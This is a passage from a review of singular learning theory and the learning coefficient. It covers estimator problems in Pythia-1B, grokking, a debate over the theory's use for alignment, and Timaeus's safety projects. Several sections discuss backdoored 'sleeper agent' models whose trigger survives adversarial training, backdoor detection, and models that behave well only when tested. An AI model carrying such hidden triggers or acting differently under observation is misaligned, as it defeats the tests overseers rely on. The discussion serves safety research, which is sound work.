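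Ji and colleagues found the same thing in a real language model, the billion-parameter Pythia-1B, on a bracket-matching task. They ran the standard estimator with these settings on the full model and five of its components at four stages of training. Every walk ended at weights where the model no longer made roughly its original predictions. The typical walk moved the weights by about three times their usual size, and nearly all the estimates were negative. Keeping the walks close enough would have required a γ of about 700,000. At that value, the pull overwhelms the gradient and the estimate no longer depends on the loss.

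In another set of runs, they gave the loss much less weight, with nβ = 1.77. The whole-model estimates then had a correlation of −0.99 with the original loss. The walk left the model's predictions about equally bad at most checkpoints, so subtracting the original loss produced nearly a mirror image of the loss curve. The commenter on the modular addition project had suspected the same effect there, although in Pythia-1B this explanation works much less well after the first 2,000 training steps.

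To fix this, Ji and colleagues changed one component at a time, used only parameter settings that preserved the predictions, and replaced the loss on the data with a measure of how far the predictions move from the trained model's. The trained model is then at a minimum by definition, which removes Alice's difficulty. But the resulting number describes how tightly the model's current behaviour constrains its parameters, and no longer determines how much posterior probability the data give to a basin.

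Within this region the loss was almost exactly parabolic. For shifts of about 2.5% of a typical weight, the parabola was accurate to within 0.04%, so Bob's claim to Alice that parabola approximations are "utterly false" is too strong here. But the curvatures ranged down to almost zero with no gap between the curved directions and the flat ones, much as Vaintrob found for singular values. As a result, the estimate rose about fourfold with each tenfold increase in the weight on the loss, over the range where it should have levelled off at λ.

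The estimates still contained some information about how the model works. Ji and colleagues ranked all 144 components by LLC and by how much removing each one changed the predictions. The rankings correlated at 0.64 on artificial bracket strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. A simple measure of total curvature gave almost the same ranking as the LLC (correlation 0.997), so the more elaborate theory added little to this comparison.

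Alice asks about models larger than 3 million parameters, and Bob's answer, "Not yet, as far as I know," is out of date. Ji and colleagues list earlier work that applied the LLC and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. Researchers can now run the estimator on models this large, but the results are harder to check because nobody knows such a model's exact λ.

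Alice also asks about the computation required, which is moderate. Each step of the random walk needs one gradient, like a step of training. Chen and colleagues used 500 steps per estimate, and Lakkapragada used between 400 and 2,000. Ji and colleagues used two walks of 210 steps for the whole model, so covering all 154 published checkpoints took about 65,000 steps on batches of eight short strings. The original training took 143,000 steps on much larger batches. The computation grows when researchers estimate every component separately, as Ji and colleagues did with nearly 50,000 estimates, or have to search for settings that work.

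### What grokking shows about SGD

In grokking, a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. This is a good test of SLT because the dataset stays fixed and the training loss is already near zero, so something other than a better fit must distinguish the generalising solution from the memorising one. Under SLT, the proposed difference is that the generalising solution has a lower LLC, which the posterior favours when the losses are equal and there is plenty of data.

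Cullen and colleagues trained small networks on addition modulo 53, with 100 random seeds. The LLC rose, then fell as accuracy on new pairs improved, while training accuracy hardly changed. The average curvature of the loss rose and fell with the LLC until the network had generalised, then began to rise while the LLC kept falling. In this experiment, therefore, the LLC measured something that curvature alone did not.

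Cullen and colleagues' formulas explain the fall less well than their summary suggests. For a network of this size, with 1,024 hidden units, the formula for memorisation gives an LLC of at most about 27,000, with the first layer treated as frozen. The formula for a generalising solution that uses every hidden unit gives about 81,000. The generalising solution would be simpler only if it effectively used no more than about a third of the units. They allow for such solutions, but they also found that the final LLC grew in proportion to the network's width. The evidence that SGD moved to a simpler basin therefore comes from the measured curves.

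A falling LLC is also hard to reconcile with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, since a Bayesian transition at large n normally needs the LLC to rise. It may be possible to reconcile them because memorising gets more complex as the training set grows. If memorising adds about one unit of LLC per stored pair, as Panickssery and Vaintrob's results suggest, and the rule has an LLC of 8p, then the rule becomes the simpler solution at around 424 training pairs for p = 53. A Bayesian learner would switch to the rule near that point. With a larger fixed dataset it would favour the rule from the start, and the long delay in SGD training would have no Bayesian counterpart.

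Lakkapragada tried to predict the delay with a law from chemistry, in which the time a reaction takes depends exponentially on the height of the energy barrier between two states. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The time they took was only weakly related to the change in free energy, and the paper's definitions conflict about which sign that change should have. In a second test, on 60 networks of the kind Chen and colleagues used, the slope of the relationship reversed when Lakkapragada changed the method for detecting transitions. Both tests compared only the states, not the barrier between them. Lakkapragada lists how to measure such barriers in neural networks as an open problem.

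## The dispute over its use for alignment

As Bob is leaving, Alice asks what all this measurement is for. Researchers can plot the learning coefficient during training and "notice something's changed, but what then?" Readers took up the question in the comments. The main sceptic, who said they had low confidence and little familiarity with SLT, was willing to ignore the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning. They asked what the theory could do to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, supposing training really did draw a model at random from the posterior.

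### The sceptic's case

The sceptic could not think of an application that was both plausible and considerably useful. A better general understanding of SGD seemed worth having and would probably help safety more than capabilities, but the sceptic thought other research could make AI safer more directly.

Bob's experiments did not change this, because the researchers could have answered the relevant questions by testing the networks directly. For example, they could have found out when the 3-million-parameter transformer learned to continue repeated phrases by giving it repeated phrases at every checkpoint. An experiment would be evidence of usefulness only if it resembled a case where direct tests fail, such as a model that behaves well whenever someone is testing it.

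The sceptic also doubted the plan to detect and classify phase transitions. A large model learns many things at once, so transitions may be happening throughout it for most of training. Its overall performance would then be an average of many S-shaped curves, which can look smooth. To pick out a single transition, researchers would first have to divide the model into parts that each change at a definite time, and the sceptic saw no reason to expect such a division to exist.

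Finally, S-shaped curves have a simpler explanation. If a skill needs several components, improving one helps little until the others work. A minimal example is the two-weight network that outputs abx, which learns slowly at first and then quickly. This explanation does not involve competing regions of a posterior. It also covers the transformer's induction heads, which depend on other heads in an earlier layer.

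### Järviniemi's reply

Järviniemi conceded much of this, agreeing that SLT had not yet revealed anything deep and concrete about a real trained model that other methods could not have found. He had heard people talk about measuring generalisation with the learning coefficient, but he wasn't sure how that would be better than testing a model's behaviour. He was more hopeful that researchers could use the coefficient to decide where to look, provided a training run had a manageable number of transitions.

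He also expected most transitions to take relatively few steps. The sceptic answered that every known example takes up more than about 5% of training on a logarithmic scale. In a run of 50,000 steps, a transition that takes up 5% ends at about 1.7 times the step at which it began. If it starts at step 1,000, it lasts about 700 steps, or 1.4% of the run. If it starts at step 20,000, it lasts more than 14,000 steps, over a quarter of the run. So both could be right about early transitions, but a late one would do little to narrow down where to look.

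The sceptic's main worry was that the behaviours important for safety probably involve a large fraction of the parameters, and that a model may learn them through a huge number of tiny transitions or without anything resembling a transition.

### Murfet's reply

Murfet joined the discussion on 10 July 2024, two days after the post appeared. He argued that the case for SLT in alignment is just the case for Bayesian statistics in alignment. Engineers choose data and a model rather than designing a neural network's behaviour directly, and training finds parameters that are probable given those choices. He argued that anyone who wants to control the result should understand how this selection works. He added that the same selection occurs in fine-tuning and when a model learns from examples in its prompt, so he expected SLT to become more relevant as models improved.

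He linked the theory to alignment by arguing that many parameter settings can have the same low loss and the same high scores on safety tests but may still behave differently in new situations. The training data may also not fully express what the developers want. A central problem is therefore to work out which of the equally good solutions training will select. According to the free energy formula, the posterior favours the one with the lowest learning coefficient, so that coefficient is the obvious thing to measure.

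Even if training always selects the solution with the lowest coefficient, that solution may not be the one the developers intended. Researchers would still have to find out what each solution does.

Murfet's answer on the experiments was stronger. Timaeus was validating a measuring tool, so it deliberately chose cases that it could check by other means. People likewise test a new thermometer in water whose temperature they already know, even though the old one could measure it too. He also thought that experiments confirming a fundamental theory support far more conclusions than isolated findings do.

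Murfet also cited the stages he had predicted, in which the loss stays roughly level while the LLC falls. Besides the one in the language model, his group had found two in small transformers trained on linear regression. In one of those two, total curvature did not seem to show the change either. He asked how anyone would know which of the thousands of quantities one could track reflected a change in the model's computation. The multi-component explanation does not cover these stages, because it accounts for drops in the loss, and the loss hardly dropped. But Murfet acknowledged that his group only partially understood these stages, so Alice could still ask "what then?"

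### The test they nearly agreed on

The sceptic accepted that the theory had made some non-trivial correct predictions, but saw them as evidence that it was true, not that it was useful. Murfet then asked what would change the sceptic's mind, and whether it would help if experiments confirmed non-trivial claims from SLT about what happens to a model during instruction fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers) or reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's judgements of its answers).

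The sceptic replied that interesting predictions in some case, or a notable improvement in predicting how models behave, would be "a large update from me". Murfet's test is similar, but a confirmed finding about a model's internal structure would pass it, while the sceptic put more emphasis on behaviour. Murfet admitted that such results had yet to arrive.

Other readers valued the theory for different reasons. One argued that few other approaches could ever support strong statements about a model before its training ends, and that such statements would be critical if models became dangerous during training or testing. Another liked that SLT gives a foundation to practitioners' rules of thumb and shows which assumptions could fail.

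A later commenter thought the post "buries the lede" by concentrating on developmental interpretability, and was much more excited that SLT extends minimum description length to neural networks. Under that principle, one chooses the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and the data. The link follows from Bob's volume argument. Halving the allowed extra loss ε shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify a setting in the smaller region. Getting down to ε = 1/n takes log₂ n halvings, or λ log₂ n bits. With λ = 5 and a million examples, that is about 100 bits. Adding the length of the data when encoded with the chosen model, nL, gives the free energy formula, apart from the choice of units.

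### The refined LLC

Murfet had announced two papers, and both appeared. In the first, his group responded to the worry that transitions happen everywhere at once by introducing the refined LLC, which can be restricted to one part of a model or one kind of data. For a single part, researchers let the random walk change only that part's weights. For a single kind of data, they measure the loss only on text of that kind, such as computer code.

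In the 3-million-parameter transformer, these measurements distinguished the attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. Different types of head followed different curves during training, and some induction heads were partly specialised for code. According to Filan's interview with Hoogland, *38.2* (2024), the group also used the refined LLC to discover the multigram circuit, which handles familiar combinations of several tokens.

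This partly answers the sceptic. Changes in a small model are easier to tell apart when each head is studied separately, but the researchers chose that division in advance, and the behaviours relevant to safety may not map onto individual heads. Restricting the data also raises Alice's question about local optima again, because a model trained on all kinds of text is generally not at a minimum of the loss on code alone. Ji and colleagues also got weak results for individual components on natural text, which is a further reason for caution.

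The second paper studied transformers that receive examples of a hidden linear rule and have to predict the next value. Some first learn ridge regression, a general method for fitting such rules, but with more training they replace it with a narrower solution specific to their training data. The later solution has a lower error but is more complex, which is the tradeoff in the free energy formula.

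In *Timaeus in 2024*, its review of the year, Timaeus itself says that correct predictions about toy models count in the theory's favour, but that the research needs more than this to make a difference.

### The promised safety projects

Murfet had also promised a funding page with applications to safety. Timaeus asked for $670,000 in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. One proposed project built on the "sleeper agents" experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to misbehave when its input contained a certain trigger. Adversarial training, which penalised the misbehaviour, did not remove it and instead taught the model to respond to a more specific trigger. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that SGD tends to make simpler modifications. In SLT's terms, removing the behaviour and narrowing the trigger may both give a low loss, and training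 would tend to produce whichever has the lower LLC. Timaeus planned to investigate this with refined LLCs.

Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, an informal adviser to Timaeus, praised the team but wanted more evidence than usual because he had seen other elegant approximations, such as the neural tangent kernel, explain little about real networks.

The appeal raised $80,680, about 12% of its target. Hoogland described the results in a closing update in August 2026:

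| Project proposed in 2024 | Result by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Explain why adversarial training hides a backdoor | A position paper, *You Are What You Eat* (2025), and further work on shaping training data |
| Detect backdoors with the refined LLC | Timaeus built no detector; other researchers succeeded with a related method |
| Study jailbreaks that use many examples in a long prompt | Timaeus did not do the project, but studied related questions |
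| Build a safety test based on a model's internals | Timaeus did not publish the main study; some ideas went into a 2025 paper on SLT and minimum description length |

Hoogland blamed the shortage of money and changes in priorities. Other funders kept Timaeus going, so money cannot be the whole explanation. The page also mentions a fifth project, already under way with the Gradient Institute in Sydney, to measure how easily further training can undo safety fine-tuning in 7-billion-parameter models. This project was the closest to the test Murfet had suggested, but Hoogland's update does not mention it.

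The successful backdoor detector is some evidence that the general approach can be useful. The detector relied on the Bayesian influence function, which Hoogland calls closely related to the data-refined LLC.

*You Are What You Eat* restates at length Murfet's argument that alignment requires understanding how training data shapes a model's internal structure and, through that structure, its behaviour in new situations. It is a position paper, so experimental evidence for the argument had to come from other work.

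### Choosing the data to get the desired solution

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes the most direct attempt to use the theory, a method for choosing training data. The method starts from the desired behaviour on new inputs and works backwards to the data that should produce it.

They first estimate susceptibilities. In the simplest case, these measure how much a solution's LLC would rise if one training example had slightly more weight. The estimates come from the same kind of random walk as the LLC, so there is no need to retrain the model for every example. If χ is the table of susceptibilities and dh lists small changes in the examples' weights, the LLCs change by about

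dμ = χ · dh,

up to a constant factor. Solving this equation for dh gives the smallest reweighting that should have a desired effect. Suppose extra weight on example A raises solution 1's LLC by 3 and solution 2's by 1, while example B does the reverse. Moving half a unit of weight from A to B then lowers solution 1's LLC by 1 and raises solution 2's by 1, so training should favour solution 1.

Wang and Murfet first applied this to the induction heads in a 3-million-parameter transformer. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens that most strongly engage these heads, which are mainly tokens that complete a repeated pair. They then multiplied these tokens' weight in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With greater weight they formed earlier, and models at the highest setting often had three, compared with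 the normal one or sometimes two.

Unsurprisingly, a model learns less about repetition when it gets no reward for predicting repeats. The theory's contribution was to find the relevant tokens, but none of the four settings includes a comparison with a simple rule for picking out repeated pairs.

The second experiment is a better test. Small transformers had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly: checking the nesting (Nested) and only comparing the numbers (Equal-Count). The omitted strings show which rule a model has learned, because only Equal-Count accepts them.

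Wang and Murfet used the susceptibilities of 30 models to identify two kinds of string that affected the rules differently. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one type and spend more of their length with closing brackets in the majority, as in "))((((". Both rules reject both kinds, so adding them to the training data does not show which rule is correct. Wang and Murfet trained 100 models on each version of the data.

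| Training data | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Raise it for Nested | Rose for Nested, barely changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Raise it for Equal-Count | Fell for both, most for Nested | 0.497 |

With the extra "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. The "almost equal" strings shifted models towards Nested, as intended, but not for the intended reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the linear equation. So the change in data had the predicted effect on the LLC in one of two attempts, while the relative LLC correctly predicted the direction of the change in behaviour in both. This is encouraging, but two attempts are a small sample.

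The results on the original data fit the Bayesian picture less well, since some models learned Nested and more learned Equal-Count. With 100,000 examples, a difference of only 1 in λ would give a Bayesian learner odds of 100,000 to 1 for the simpler rule, other things being equal. The random starting point must therefore have had a large influence, unless the two coefficients were almost the same or the constant terms cancelled the difference. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the claim that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours is still a hypothesis.

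This experiment comes closest to what the sceptic asked for, because it used SLT to change how models behave on unfamiliar inputs. But Wang and Murfet needed models that had learned each rule, and they found these by testing models on the omitted strings, which is the kind of direct test the sceptic had recommended. Someone worried about a deceptive model might have neither a reliable test nor an honest model for comparison. Wang and Murfet also say that the link between the quantities they control and safety properties needs further study, and that susceptibilities require a lot of computation.

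### An outside assessment and a larger organisation

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a broad review of interpretability research from November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues give support to both sides. They call the LLC a successful signature of a model's effective complexity and say it lets researchers observe transitions and compare models with the same training loss. They also describe developmental interpretability as aiming mainly at scientific explanation rather than prediction or intervention. That description fits the 2023 agenda better than it fits *Patterning*, whose purpose is to intervene.

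The review assigns forecasting and control to a separate programme, Interpretability Across Time, which has already produced results close to what the sceptic's test requires. In one study that Barez and colleagues cite, a model's internal activations before fine-tuning predicted its alignment scores afterwards. In others, filtering hazardous material out of the training data made it much harder for later fine-tuning to restore the missing knowledge. If simpler methods can do this, SLT's predictions about fine-tuning would have to be better than the alternatives or take less compute, as well as being correct.

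Timaeus's researchers will have more money to attempt this. Resolution, which they joined in June 2026, has a grant of $160 million, about 2,000 times what the 2024 appeal raised. The grant also supports other approaches, so it is not a judgment on SLT in particular. Hoogland says that research inspired by the sleeper agents project is continuing.
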